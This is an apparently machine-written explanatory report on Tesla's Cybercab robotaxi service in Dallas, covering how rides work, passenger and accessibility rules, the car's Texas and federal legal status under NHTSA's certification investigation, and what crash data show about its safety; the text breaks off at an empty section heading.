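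Riders can change their destination in the phone app, but Tesla's guide describes no way to choose the route, and a support agent told a Texas rider in August that he couldn't reroute a car. A rider who dislikes a detour can pick a new destination or get out, but may not be able to correct the route.

On arrival, the car parks and flashes its hazard lights again. The rider touches "Open" on the screen or lightly lifts the door lever, collects any luggage, and completes the trip in the app. The doors then close by themselves. In a Model Y, passengers have to shut the doors, and if they leave one open, nobody is on board to close it. Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Rules* warn that an open door may affect the car's ability to move.

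After the ride, Tesla uses the cabin camera to check for mess and forgotten belongings. It charges $50 for spills and minor stains and $150 for severe messes, such as those from smoking, according to Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi*. The company keeps lost property for ten business days.

### Ending a ride early

A rider who wants to get out before the destination can touch "Pull Over" on the car's screen or in the app. The Cybercab then stops at the side of the road as soon as it safely can, which may take longer on a highway.

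The car also has a physical Stop button between the two ceiling lights. Pressing it makes the car pull over, ends the ride and connects the rider to Robotaxi Support. Tesla's guide reserves the button for emergencies on one page, but on another lists it beside "Pull Over" for situations that are "not immediately dangerous". This inconsistency probably does little harm, since the car pulls over in either case. The button may matter most if the touchscreen freezes.

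The most drastic method is to pull the door lever firmly all the way up, which releases the door mechanically. The car then ends the trip and stops in its lane as soon as it safely can, although at highway speed it might pull over instead. Tesla reserves this method for imminent danger or for a car that keeps going after a request to pull over. Stopping in the lane is probably faster than pulling over, but the rider may have to step out into traffic.

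The same lever opens the door normally at the end of a ride or triggers the emergency release, depending on how far the rider pulls it. A light pull does nothing while the car is driving. A full pull in a parked car opens the door but can damage the window or trim, so Tesla asks riders to use the screen when they can.

If the car has lost power, riders get out by pulling the mechanical release. The window may shatter if it is fully closed, so Tesla tells riders to turn their heads away before pulling. The door may also be heavy and may not stay open by itself. Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026), a manual for rescue crews, says the release may not work as designed if a collision has damaged the doors. Crews might then have to cut the passengers out.

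After a collision, Tesla's robotaxis should stop in their lane, turn on their hazard lights and open a voice connection to Support. Tesla says it will call 911 if nobody in the car answers. If the car keeps moving after a crash, riders should touch "Pull Over". In a medical emergency or any other danger, Tesla tells riders to call 911 before contacting the company.

### When staff can hear or see the cabin

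According to Tesla's guide, the Cybercab sends cabin audio to Tesla when the rider contacts Support or the car detects a safety event. Staff may also review a short recording of the moments around such an event, which implies that the car stores some sound before anyone asks for help. An orange symbol on the screen shows that the microphone is in use.

Staff may look through the cabin camera while speaking to a rider or helping in an emergency. A green symbol shows that the camera is active, but not necessarily that a person is watching, because the car also uses the camera to detect whether seats are occupied. Riders can choose to share camera data with Tesla to improve the service, and Tesla says it does not link that data to their accounts.

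Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice* describes broader collection of camera and sound data by default, but only for early-access riders. Tesla opened the Dallas Cybercab to the public, so this shouldn't apply to most riders there.

### Who and what the Cybercab can carry

Tesla does not allow anyone under 13 in the Cybercab "at this time". The whole service had the same limit until March 27, 2026, when Tesla lowered it to eight, according to Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Lowers Minimum Rider Age to 8 Years Old*. Riders aged 8 to 17 need a parent, guardian or other authorized adult with them for the whole trip. Tesla issued the Cybercab guide more than five months after lowering the general limit, so the stricter limit is probably deliberate.

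The Cybercab has no LATCH anchors, the metal fittings that secure child seats in American cars. But Tesla seems to have designed the car with children in mind. The guide explains how to secure a booster seat with the seat belt and says a large folded stroller fits in the trunk. The Emergency Response Guide says a child seat does not fit on the driver's side of test Cybercabs with steering wheels, which suggests that one does fit there in the standard car. Tesla could therefore lower the age limit later without redesigning the seats.

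For now, a parent riding with a ten-year-old needs a Model Y. Because they are a party of two, an app that assigned cars only by party size and availability could send them a Cybercab. The four booking steps in Tesla's guide don't include entering a child's age, and the company hasn't explained how it prevents this mismatch.

The *Rider Rules* require anyone who books a Robotaxi or rides alone to be at least 18. The person who books must travel with any guests and can't order a car for someone else. The available version of these rules dates from before Tesla lowered the minimum age to eight, so other parts may have changed. If they haven't, a 16-year-old can't take a Cybercab home alone, and nobody can send a car to pick up an elderly parent.

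Tesla allows service animals but not pets. Tesla's *Robotaxi Service Animal Policy* says riders don't need to prove their animal's status, although Support may ask which tasks it performs. The policy welcomes "small" service animals, and it is unclear how it applies to large guide dogs. The electric-vehicle news site EVwire reported that Tesla had demonstrated the Cybercab for visually impaired passengers traveling with a service dog, so the company evidently expects at least some dogs to fit.

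The Cybercab isn't designed for passengers who need to stay in their wheelchairs. It has braille labels, and its seats should make it easier for people with limited mobility to move across from a wheelchair, but the chair has to go in the trunk, which Tesla says has room for one small folded wheelchair. With no driver to help, the rider or a companion has to fold the chair and lift it in, which rules out the car for some people who could take an ordinary taxi. EVwire noted that no major US operator had a fully driverless fleet of wheelchair-accessible vehicles.

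The Cybercab has a lot of luggage space for a two-seat car. Its trunk holds 20.2 cubic feet and up to 220 pounds. Tesla's examples of what fits include two checked suitcases with two carry-on bags, and two carry-ons with two sets of golf clubs in travel bags. Two passengers going to an airport are therefore more likely to be limited by where the car goes than by how much luggage it holds.

### Moving a car that has stopped

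The Cybercab's lack of a steering wheel matters most when a car blocks the road. With either model, Tesla wants police officers or firefighters to contact Support first so that a remote operator can try to move the car.

If that fails with a Model Y, an officer can drive the car away. Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026) requires the officer to be in uniform and show a badge to a camera on the pillar behind the front door. Tesla then checks the officer's identity and unlocks the controls.

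The Cybercab has a limited substitute for these controls. Gizmodo's *First Responders May Have to Push Tesla's Cybercabs* quotes Tesla's manual as saying the car "can be manually moved with onboard vehicle controls" in some situations. These onboard controls are probably the virtual joystick that two Austin riders found on their touchscreens in September. Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* describes a gray box for steering the car forwards, backwards and sideways, with buttons to stop and honk.

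Neither rider could move the car with the joystick. Both cars appeared to have come from Tesla charging stations, so employees may use it to position cars at chargers. First responders can get access by calling Support and showing a badge. A trained person in the cabin may therefore be able to move a stranded Cybercab if Tesla grants access and the touchscreen works.

Crews can also push an undamaged Cybercab a very short distance to clear the road, but they need Tesla's help to do this, according to the Emergency Response Guide. The car must be in Neutral, because pushing it in gear can overheat the motor and create a risk of electric shock. The parking brake comes on if the car rolls faster than 5 mph or loses power from its low-voltage battery, which runs systems such as the screen and door locks.

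Gizmodo highlighted an instruction in the Emergency Response Guide to turn the front wheels by hand. This is a step for winching the car onto a tow truck and isn't on the page about pushing. Crews probably wouldn't have to steer a rolling Cybercab by its tires, but without a steering wheel they would have trouble pushing it around a corner.

Texas firefighters consider these arrangements inadequate and have asked federal regulators to require a steering wheel in self-driving cars (Wilkins, 2026, *Firefighters Say There's a Glaring Issue With Tesla's Cybercab*). Another concern is that the touchscreen controls might not work for a firefighter with gloves or dirty hands, or in a damaged car (Chemello, 2026, *Tesla Cybercab's Touchscreen Is Already Proving To Be A Problem*). Tesla's manual warns that the screen may have no power after a collision.

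After a serious crash, a steering wheel would help less than the firefighters' demand might suggest. When a Model Y's airbags deploy, the car cuts its high-voltage power, and Tesla tells crews not to roll it unless they can first put it into Tow Mode. Either car may then need a tow truck. The Model Y's advantage is clearest when an undamaged car stops and won't move, like the one a Dallas rider filmed in the middle of a road in August.

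Some Cybercabs have steering wheels and pedals. Tesla uses them for testing, and *What's The Difference Between A Tesla Cybercab And A Robotaxi?* (Loynds, 2026) mentions sightings of such cars with drivers in them. They differ from the version Tesla describes to riders.

### What differs in the car and what differs in the service

The table compares the Cybercab with the Model Y as Tesla uses it in the Robotaxi service.

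| | Cybercab | Model Y robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Two | Three |
| Controls | No steering wheel or pedals; on-screen joystick for authorized people | Steering wheel and pedals, off limits to riders |
| Doors | Two, automatic | Four, which riders open and close |
| Starting the ride | Button on the car's screen | Button in the phone app |
| Luggage and weight | 220 lb in the trunk | 800 lb for the whole load |
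| Minimum age | 13 | 8, with an adult |
| Moving a stopped car | Remote operator, joystick, a short push, or tow truck | Remote operator, verified officer at the wheel, or tow truck |

Tesla's rules allow at most three passengers in a Model Y, and The Blaze, a conservative news outlet, also reported three. Loynds gives the number as four, which is how many seats remain when nobody may sit behind the steering wheel. The Blaze wrote that nobody could sit in the front, but Tesla's rules bar only the front-left seat. A party of four has to split up whichever model comes. Tesla could allow four passengers in a Model Y by changing its rule, but the Cybercab has only two seats.

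The age limits are also policy, while the doors and the missing steering wheel are part of the Cybercab's design. Kothari reported that Tesla plans a version of the Model Y without a steering wheel or pedals, so that difference may not last long.

The two cars should behave similarly on the road. The Autopian's *The First Responder's Guide To The Tesla Cybercab Was Released* quotes long passages from the Cybercab's manual that are nearly identical to those in the Model Y plan. Tesla designed both cars to follow hand signals from first responders and paths marked with cones, and to pull over when a police car follows with its lights and siren on. Both cars flash their hazard lights at about twice the normal speed when self-driving mode has switched off after a stop or crash.

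Between bookings, the Model Y goes to a charging station or parking lot, while the Cybercab may also roam its service area. Roaming could shorten waits by keeping cars closer to riders, but would add empty miles. The two cars may just as well behave the same way, if Tesla updated the wording in one manual and not the other.

Under the Model Y plan, Tesla also accepts no new rides when it expects extreme conditions, such as flooding or icy roads. A car caught in them should pull over and park until Support can recover it or its passengers. Police and fire departments can ask Tesla to keep its cars at least 1,000 feet away from an emergency or road closure, normally for about an hour. If the Cybercab follows the same procedures, as the similar manuals suggest, such a closure could temporarily block a rider's pick-up point or destination.

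### Which car the app sends

Engadget reported that at the Austin launch, the app assigned the car and riders couldn't request a Cybercab. An app update on September 3 had added the Cybercab and a display of how many people each car seats. Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi App Adds Official Cybercab Support and Seating Display* (2026) guessed from the display that Tesla expected riders to choose between the models, but Engadget's report a day later contradicted this.

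Kothari wrote on November 19 that Dallas riders "can order a Cybercab" through the app, which could mean either that they can select one or only that the app might send one. Tesla has not announced an option to choose the car, so Dallas most likely uses the same system as Austin. A rider who wants to try the Cybercab may have to book more than once.

A family of three is too large for a Cybercab. As long as Tesla also runs Model Ys in the city, the family can take one of those instead of hiring two Cybercabs, which The Autopian complained it would have to do. But because the family can use only part of the fleet, it may wait longer than a couple would. That disadvantage will grow if Cybercabs come to make up most of the cars in Dallas, as Musk intends for the service as a whole.

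## May a car without a steering wheel or pedals carry the public in Dallas?

The Cybercab may carry the public in Dallas for now. Texas lets companies carry passengers in cars that nobody can drive, and Dallas has almost no power to stop them. Whether the car meets federal safety standards is unsettled. Tesla has certified that it meets all those that apply, and has not asked for an exemption. NHTSA opened an investigation into that certification on September 3, the day the car entered service in Austin, but has announced no finding. Until it does, Tesla can keep running the cars.

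### The Texas authorization

The federal government sets safety standards for new cars, while the states decide who may operate them on the road. The main Texas law on driverless cars is Senate Bill 2807 of 2025. Under this law, a company needs state authorization before it uses driverless vehicles to transport passengers or goods commercially, according to *Chapter 220* (2025), the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) rules that implement it.

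The law took effect on September 1, 2025, but at first it only allowed state agencies to start preparing. TxDMV's notice about its application system is dated April 21, 2026, three days after Tesla opened its Dallas service, so Tesla probably gave its first driverless rides in the city before it needed an authorization.

An applicant vouches for its own cars. According to TxDMV (2026), it must certify that each vehicle:

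- complies with Texas traffic and motor vehicle laws
- has the required recording device
- uses an automated driving system that complies with federal law
- can reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a safe stop, if the system fails
- has a proper title, registration and insurance

The company must also certify that the Texas Department of Public Safety has received its plan for dealing with emergency crews. If the application is complete, TxDMV "shall approve the application" and issue an operating number, and the authorization does not expire, according to the text of the law on the legal website Counsel Stack.

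Tesla could add 200 Cybercabs to the Texas register in one afternoon under the authorization it already held, because the certification requirements don't call for a state inspector to test each car. Companies have 30 days to report material changes to the information they submitted, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*.

The state's main power comes after approval, when TxDMV can suspend or revoke a company's authorization if its vehicles endanger the public, or leave the authorization in place and restrict how the company operates. It could presumably stop the Cybercab and let the Model Ys continue.

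Tesla's use of remote operators doesn't seem to be a legal obstacle. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* deleted the words "without any intervention or supervision by a human operator" from the older definition of an automated driving system, probably because the new definition also includes Level 3 systems, which can hand the driving back to a person. But the deletion makes it harder to argue that a car falls outside the law because an employee sometimes helps it remotely.

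In 2021, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 3026* gave driverless vehicles their own part of the state transportation code, including a section on equipment. That section exempts cars designed to be driven only by software from state equipment rules that exist for the benefit of a human driver. Texas therefore seems to have no rule of its own that would bar the Cybercab from its roads for lacking a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors.

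The Texas authorization still depends partly on federal law, because Tesla has to certify that its driving system complies with that law. The certification covers only the driving system, so if NHTSA decided that the Cybercab needed a brake pedal, Tesla could argue that the pedal isn't part of that system and that its Texas certification was still true. TxDMV might reject this argument, and no such case seems to have tested the wording.

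### The ride-hailing license

Tesla also needs a Texas license as a "transportation network company", the legal term for a ride-hailing business. In August 2025, the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation gave a subsidiary, Tesla Robotaxi LLC, a license valid until August 6, 2026. Tesla has presumably renewed it, because it has kept offering rides in the state since then and has expanded to two more Texas cities.

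This license is for arranging rides and is separate from the TxDMV authorization for the driverless cars. Senate Bill 2807 also addressed the ride-hailing rules to accommodate driverless cars, according to a summary by the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

### What Dallas can do

Dallas can't require its own permit for the Cybercab, limit the number of cars or ban them. The 2021 law made state law the only source of rules on operating driverless vehicles, "including any commercial use". The legislature amended that section in 2025 but gave the new rule-making powers to state bodies. These are the Public Safety Commission and TxDMV's board, according to the legislature's official analysis of the bill. The Dallas City Council could lobby the state or Tesla against the Cybercab, but a vote against the car would have no legal effect on the service.

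The city's police can still enforce traffic law. When nobody is driving, responsibility depends on who counts as the operator. TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation*, a handout for police, defines the operator as the person or entity that "causes the Automated Driving System to engage". For a Cybercab, that is almost certainly Tesla rather than the passenger, because the car has driven itself to the pick-up point on Tesla's instructions before the passenger touches "Start Ride".

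Dallas probably has more influence at Love Field, because it owns the airport and can set terms for businesses that use it. Those terms might affect where a Cybercab can pick up travelers, but not whether the car is legal on the streets outside.

### Federal standards that assume a driver

NHTSA doesn't approve new car models before they go on sale. The manufacturer certifies that its vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), and the agency can investigate afterwards. Tesla certified the Cybercab itself, as every manufacturer does with its cars (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). The dispute is over whether a company can truthfully certify a car that lacks controls named in the standards.

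The clearest problem is the missing brake pedal. FMVSS 135, the standard for passenger car brakes, states that "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control." Service brakes are the ones a driver normally uses to slow down. A Cybercab can brake, but it has no pedal for passengers to press.

*Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that NHTSA has also asked Tesla about the requirements for mirrors and for turn signals that switch off when the steering wheel rotates back. A car without a steering wheel can switch off its turn signals with software, but that might not satisfy a rule written for cars that have one.

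NHTSA is rewriting some of these rules. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles designed to be driven only by automated systems (Alvarez, 2026, *NHTSA moves to drop manual brake-pedal requirement for driverless-only vehicles*). By September, the agency counted eight such rulemaking projects begun over the previous year, including changes to the standards for windshield wipers, lighting and rearview mirrors.

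The brake proposal was not final on September 5, according to Gear Live's *Tesla Said the Cybercab Is Legal. NHTSA Wants to See the Homework* (2026). NHTSA said it hoped to finish the updates "in the coming months" and that the existing standards would "remain in force" until then, so the proposal alone does not permit Tesla to leave out the pedal.

### The exemption Tesla did not request

A manufacturer whose car doesn't meet a standard can apply for a Part 555 exemption. It must show in detail, with test results, that the car is at least as safe overall as one that complies. According to the trade publication WardsAuto (2026), it must also show that meeting the standard would seriously hurt sales. NHTSA simplified the process in 2025. An exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year.

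That limit would be a serious problem for Tesla. Under it, Musk's two million Cybercabs would take 800 years. Tesla's factory can build 125,000 a year, so at full capacity the company would use up a year's allowance in about a week. Even at the rate Tesla added Cybercabs to the Texas register this fall, about 12 a day, it would reach the limit in seven months.

In 2022, Zoox self-certified a robotaxi without human controls, and NHTSA opened an investigation. They disagreed for about two years until Zoox agreed to seek an exemption, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). Zoox received the exemption in July 2026, which allowed it to start charging passengers but limited it to 2,500 vehicles a year.

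GDN Online noted that federal law also lets established manufacturers put an unlimited number of cars without manual controls on the road for testing. This exemption probably doesn't cover the Cybercab service, because WardsAuto reported that Tesla was charging for Cybercab rides in Austin, and Tesla relies instead on its own certification that the cars comply.

### What NHTSA has done since September

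NHTSA opened its investigation on the day of the Austin launch but did not announce it until September 4. On launch day it said only that it was in contact with Tesla and "evaluating the situation". It has since ordered Tesla to answer questions under oath, and Tesla has answered them confidentially.

NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the document that opened the case, records that Tesla told the agency it had certified the Cybercab as compliant with "all applicable" standards. Tesla also said it planned to add vehicles and locations gradually, so NHTSA knew about the intended expansion well before the Dallas launch. Stan reported that, according to the agency, Tesla had not petitioned for an exemption.

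The investigation, called an audit query, initially covered an estimated 1,000 Cybercabs, although the Texas register listed only 45 at the time. No crash prompted it. NHTSA wants to know how Tesla reached its conclusion, particularly how much that conclusion depended on treating some standards as inapplicable. Because the investigation concerns the Cybercab's certification, its outcome should matter as much for the cars in Dallas as for those in Austin.

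On September 10, the agency followed up its audit query, a request for information, with a special order, which is a legal demand. The order contained 21 requests. Tesla could face penalties of up to $139 million if it fails to answer fully and truthfully, according to *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026).

NHTSA asked whether a person can drive the Cybercab with temporary controls attached, whether Tesla relied on such controls to certify it and, if so, for which standards. If Tesla certified the design with a pedal, which some of its test cars have, and then removed the pedal, it would have to explain why this didn't break a separate federal ban on disabling required safety equipment. Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026) stressed that the order does not establish that Tesla did this.

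NHTSA also demanded any evidence that the car fails a standard, including tests that Tesla considered invalid, and a full justification for each decision by Tesla that a standard did not apply. It reminded Tesla that a manufacturer can't certify compliance with the foot-control requirement without a foot-operated brake. The reminder strongly suggests how the agency reads its rule, though it is not yet a ruling on the Cybercab.

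The answers were due on September 30. Tesla asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA gave it until October 30. Tesla responded, but the public version of its filing consists of one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." Tesla opened the Cybercab service in Dallas less than three weeks after the extended deadline.

As of October 23, NHTSA had not announced any finding that the Cybercab breaks the rules, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026), and it seems not to have announced one by early December. This is weak evidence that Tesla's answers satisfied the agency, since its dispute with Zoox lasted about two years.

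### Tesla's case and the case against it

Tesla's sworn answers are secret, so outsiders have to infer its argument from its certification and NHTSA's questions. The argument probably rests on the word "applicable". On this reading, a rule about how a driver brakes has no purpose in a car without a driver, so it doesn't apply to the Cybercab, and Tesla can certify the car without meeting it. Lambert, who is critical of Tesla, also expects this to be its main defense.

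NHTSA's plans support part of this argument. The agency would hardly propose to stop requiring a brake pedal in driverless cars if it thought they needed one to be safe. Tesla's engineering chief, Lars Moravy, said on an earnings call that the company had been "open and honest" with NHTSA about the Cybercab for years. He added, "I feel like we have a partner there", but stopped short of claiming that the two were "in lockstep".

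The same proposal also supports the critics, because NHTSA would have little reason to create an exception for driverless cars if the pedal rule already didn't apply to them. Agencies sometimes amend a rule just to remove doubt, but NHTSA has said that the current standards remain in force. The brake rule also refers to a foot control without any condition about who is driving, at least in the sentence NHTSA quoted to Tesla.

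Critics also point out that federal law forbids a company from certifying a car if it has reason to know, using reasonable care, that the certificate is false or misleading in an important respect. Tesla knew about Zoox's long dispute and the proposal to change the brake rule, so it is harder for the company to say it overlooked the problem. It could still say it considered the rule and honestly interpreted it differently.

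Tesla's approach may also be unfair to Zoox, which accepted a limit of 2,500 vehicles a year, while Tesla avoided a limit by declaring that its car complies. If NHTSA accepts Tesla's reading, other companies will have little reason to apply for exemptions for similar cars.

The critics seem to have the better legal argument about the brake pedal. The standards are legal requirements, and Tesla can't ignore one just because it expects NHTSA to change it. Tesla's case is stronger on whether passengers are worse off without the pedal, because nobody in a Cybercab is supposed to be driving, and a passenger who grabbed the controls at the wrong moment could cause a crash.

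Axios called the situation a game of chicken. Tesla is betting that its interpretation will survive or that the government will change the rules before the disagreement has serious consequences. A rule change in time is plausible because the Trump administration wants to remove barriers to driverless cars. Still, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, defended the investigation by saying the agency must "ensure that all of our laws are followed".

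### If NHTSA finds against Tesla

An adverse finding would probably lead to a recall. Under US law, a manufacturer whose cars fail a safety standard normally has to notify the owners and fix the problem for free. The fix can be as easy as a software update. In 2025, Tesla used one to correct parking lights on some of its cars that were too bright for the lighting standard, according to a recall letter from NHTSA (2025).

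Tesla can't add a brake pedal with a software update. It would have to install one, which would defeat the purpose of the car, or find a legal way to leave the Cybercab as it is. It could ask NHTSA to exempt it from the recall on the grounds that the violation is inconsequential to safety, or it could challenge the finding in court.

Tesla could also apply for an exemption, but that might not help the cars already in Dallas, because exemptions are meant for vehicles built after NHTSA grants them. A new brake rule might not help those cars either, because a car normally has to meet the standards in force when it was made. If NHTSA dropped the pedal requirement in 2027, a Cybercab built in 2026 wouldn't automatically become compliant. NHTSA would have little reason to pursue the older cars over a requirement it had just abolished, but it could still choose to.

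A finding of noncompliance could affect new cars sooner. A manufacturer may not sell or put into service new vehicles that it knows to be noncompliant, so Tesla might have to stop adding Cybercabs even while it argued about the existing ones. The finding would also complicate the private sales that Tesla began in November. Kothari wrote on the day of the Dallas launch that it was unclear how privately owned Cybercabs would meet the federal standards. The same is unclear for the cars in the Robotaxi fleet, but those would be simpler to recall because Tesla owns them.

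A sudden shutdown in Dallas seems unlikely without evidence of danger on the road. NHTSA has let the service expand during the investigation, and its dispute with Zoox ended with an exemption. If Tesla had to withdraw the Cybercabs, it could still serve the city with Model Ys, which the investigation doesn't cover.

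## How safe is the service, as far as the data show?

Tesla's Robotaxis have a good injury record so far when driving without a safety monitor. In October 2026 the company reported about 3.1 million such miles with no injuries, and it would expect human drivers to have nine injury crashes over that distance. Crash reports to NHTSA include one driverless crash that led to a hospitalization, which is still far fewer than nine. The Dallas miles are too few to show the same for that city. The Cybercab's safety is largely unknown because Tesla hasn't published separate mileage for it.

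### What Tesla counted

Tesla published its first Robotaxi safety report on October 22, 2026. According to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), the fleet had driven 4.99 million kilometers (about 3.1 million miles) by October 18 with no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. Tesla used police data to estimate that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes (about 2.9 per million miles) and four airbag deployments over the same distance.

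The total appears to include only miles without a safety monitor or driver. IT之家 described the Dallas miles that way, and *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) did the same for Austin. DoNews' AI-written brief lists California among the states covered, which would be odd because Tesla's cars there have a driver in the front seat.

Tesla's other mileage figures also suggest that its total includes few California miles. *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) reports that the company claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles in late July and one million on September 3. In the week ending October 18, Tesla drove 558,000 miles, its highest weekly figure up to then. At that pace of growth, driverless miles alone would reach about three million by mid-October.

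It is less clear how Tesla built the human benchmark. DoNews mentions police data but not which roads they cover or whether Tesla corrected them for unreported crashes. Tesla's methodology for its separate report on supervised FSD cites an NHTSA estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. If the Robotaxi benchmark of nine injury crashes leaves those out, human drivers would have had about 13. If it includes them, police would have recorded only about six of the nine.

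### How surprising is a record of zero?

If crashes happen independently of each other and human drivers would be expected to have λ of them, the chance that they would match Tesla's record of none by luck is e^−λ. With nine expected crashes, that chance is about one in 8,100.

Tesla's cars had driven 608,130 miles in Dallas without a monitor by October 18. By the same formula, human drivers at Tesla's benchmark rate would average about 1.8 injury crashes over that distance and would have none about 17% of the time.

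| Type of crash | Miles | Expected of human drivers | Chance of none |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Any injury | All cities | 9 | 0.01% |
| Any injury | Dallas | 1.8 | 17% |
| Airbag deployment | All cities | 4 | 1.8% |
| Airbag deployment | Dallas | 0.8 | 46% |
| Serious or fatal injury | All cities | 0.7 | 52% |
| Serious or fatal injury | Dallas | 0.1 | 88% |

The last two rows use a human benchmark from Waymo, 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have about a 50% chance of driving Tesla's 3.1 million miles without such a crash. Tesla would need roughly 14 million miles without one before human drivers' chance of matching its record fell to 5%. Its record so far therefore provides evidence about injuries in general, most of which are minor, but very little about deaths and serious injuries.

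With no injury crashes in 3.1 million miles, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one per million miles (the upper 95% confidence limit), about a third of Tesla's human benchmark. For Dallas alone, the limit is 4.9 per million, well above the benchmark, so the miles driven there are too few to rule out that the cars are more dangerous in the city than human drivers.

The website Live in the Future reached a similar result when it ran this kind of test on Tesla's 380,000 miles in July. At a benchmark of 2.78 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers had about a 35% chance of driving that far without an injury crash. Tesla would need a little over one million injury-free miles in Dallas to bring that chance down to 5%. It may well have driven that many there by now, but it would have to show that nobody was hurt in the additional miles.

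### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that Tesla's miles were about as risky as those in the benchmark, but they may have been easier. Tesla chooses the service area and plans to stop accepting rides in extreme conditions such as flooding. Most of the 3.1 million miles also came before the service ran around the clock, so fewer of them were driven late at night, when drunk and tired drivers push up the human crash rate. If the right number to expect were 4.5 injury crashes, half of Tesla's figure, the chance of having none would rise to only about 1%, so having none would still be strong evidence.

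Another difference is that a Robotaxi on its way to a pick-up has nobody inside, while a human-driven car always has at least one person who could be hurt. Two fleets could therefore crash equally often but have different injury rates. Tesla hasn't said how many miles its cars drove empty.

The assumption that crashes are independent is fairly reasonable for human drivers but less so for Tesla's cars, because they all run FSD. A fault in one software update could affect the whole fleet at once, even if earlier versions had a good record.

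Nearly all of the 608,130 miles in the Dallas figure must have come from Model Ys, because the Cybercab wasn't yet carrying the public in the city in October. Those miles are still some evidence about the Cybercab, since FSD drives both cars on many of the same streets. But the Cybercab has a different body, and Tesla would have to show that the software handles it equally well.

### What companies report to NHTSA

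The main check on Tesla's account is NHTSA's Standing General Order, which makes companies report certain crashes involving automated driving, including those that another driver caused. The companies write the reports themselves. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) gave an early count in February. The total had reached 43 by the end of September, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article highly critical of Tesla.

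Of those 43 crashes, 19 happened with a safety monitor in the car and 24 without one. The driverless crashes began in May, with three a month through July, nine in August and six in September.

Most of the crashes seem to have been minor. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) mentions cars hitting poles and dumpsters, and one contact with an SUV at 0.4 mph. Austin police lieutenant William White said the city had seen no major Robotaxi crashes and police had issued the cars no traffic citations, according to Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record*. He probably said this before the increase in August.

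Three of the 43 crashes caused injuries. Tesla's safety report doesn't cover two of them because a monitor was aboard. The third, by Motorhead's reading of the data, involved a driverless car and an injury that required hospitalization. It happened by the end of September, within the period for which Tesla reported no injuries.

It is unclear why the two accounts differ. Tesla may have counted only injuries that appear in police reports, to match its benchmark, or left out crashes in which a remote operator was driving. Motorhead may also have misread the entry. The disagreement affects how far Tesla's reporting can be trusted, but it changes the statistics very little. Human drivers would be expected to have nine injury crashes, and would have one or none only about 0.1% of the time.

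An injury can also be reported late. In December 2025, Tesla added minor injuries and a hospitalization to its report of a July 2025 crash, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026). The company published its October safety report four days after the last mile it covers, which left little time for such corrections.

For months, outsiders couldn't judge who was at fault in Tesla's crashes. NHTSA lets companies withhold details as confidential business information, and Fortune (2026) reported in February that Tesla was using this provision to leave out its descriptions of what happened. Four other self-driving companies, Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nuro, all provided theirs. Electrek found Tesla still withholding every description in March. Motorhead drew on several of them in November, so Tesla must have started releasing at least some.

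Neither Motorhead nor Loynds gives the number of Robotaxi crashes in Dallas. If the city's share of the 24 driverless crashes matched its share of the October mileage, about five happened there, but the true number could easily be two or eight. The federal data also don't show how often cars behaved badly without crashing. The Dallas car that tried to pull over on a highway frightened its passenger, but it would belong in the data only if it had crashed.

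### The Cybercab's eight crashes

NHTSA's data included eight Cybercab crashes by mid-November, according to Loynds. Four involved driverless cars in Austin. The other four happened in Austin, Philadelphia, Tampa and Lehi, Utah, in cars with a steering wheel, pedals and a human supervisor. None of the eight was in Dallas, where the public service had not yet begun.

The driverless Cybercabs were all moving at about 5 mph or less, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. Loynds describes one car that hit a pothole at 5 mph, one that another vehicle hit in a parking lot, and one that was rear-ended in traffic. A fourth crossed a sidewalk and drove off the curb at 3 mph, which is worrying even at that speed because someone could have been walking there.

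The supervised cars crashed at higher speeds. One collided with a passenger car at 53 mph, and the crash report lists the injuries as "unknown". The car in Lehi hit an SUV at 11 mph, and nobody went to hospital. *Tesla Cybercab loses its entire door panel in a Philadelphia crash* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash from around the start of October, when the cause and fault were unknown. This may be the Philadelphia crash in NHTSA's data or a later one.

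Loynds and Webtekno disagree about injuries. Loynds describes a 5 mph crash in Austin that caused a minor injury and involved a hospital, but doesn't make clear whether anyone was supervising the car. Webtekno reports that both Cybercab crashes with injuries happened during higher-speed driving with a test driver. If Webtekno is right, the driverless injury crash that Motorhead found must have involved a Model Y.

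Four minor driverless crashes in about two months are not alarming in themselves, but nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate or compare it with the Model Y's without the Cybercab's mileage. The Cybercab also started under easier conditions, since Tesla initially stopped the Austin service at 11 p.m., according to Loynds. NHTSA is investigating the Cybercab's certification, not these crashes, so its investigation may not produce a crash rate either.

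### Crashes with a remote operator driving

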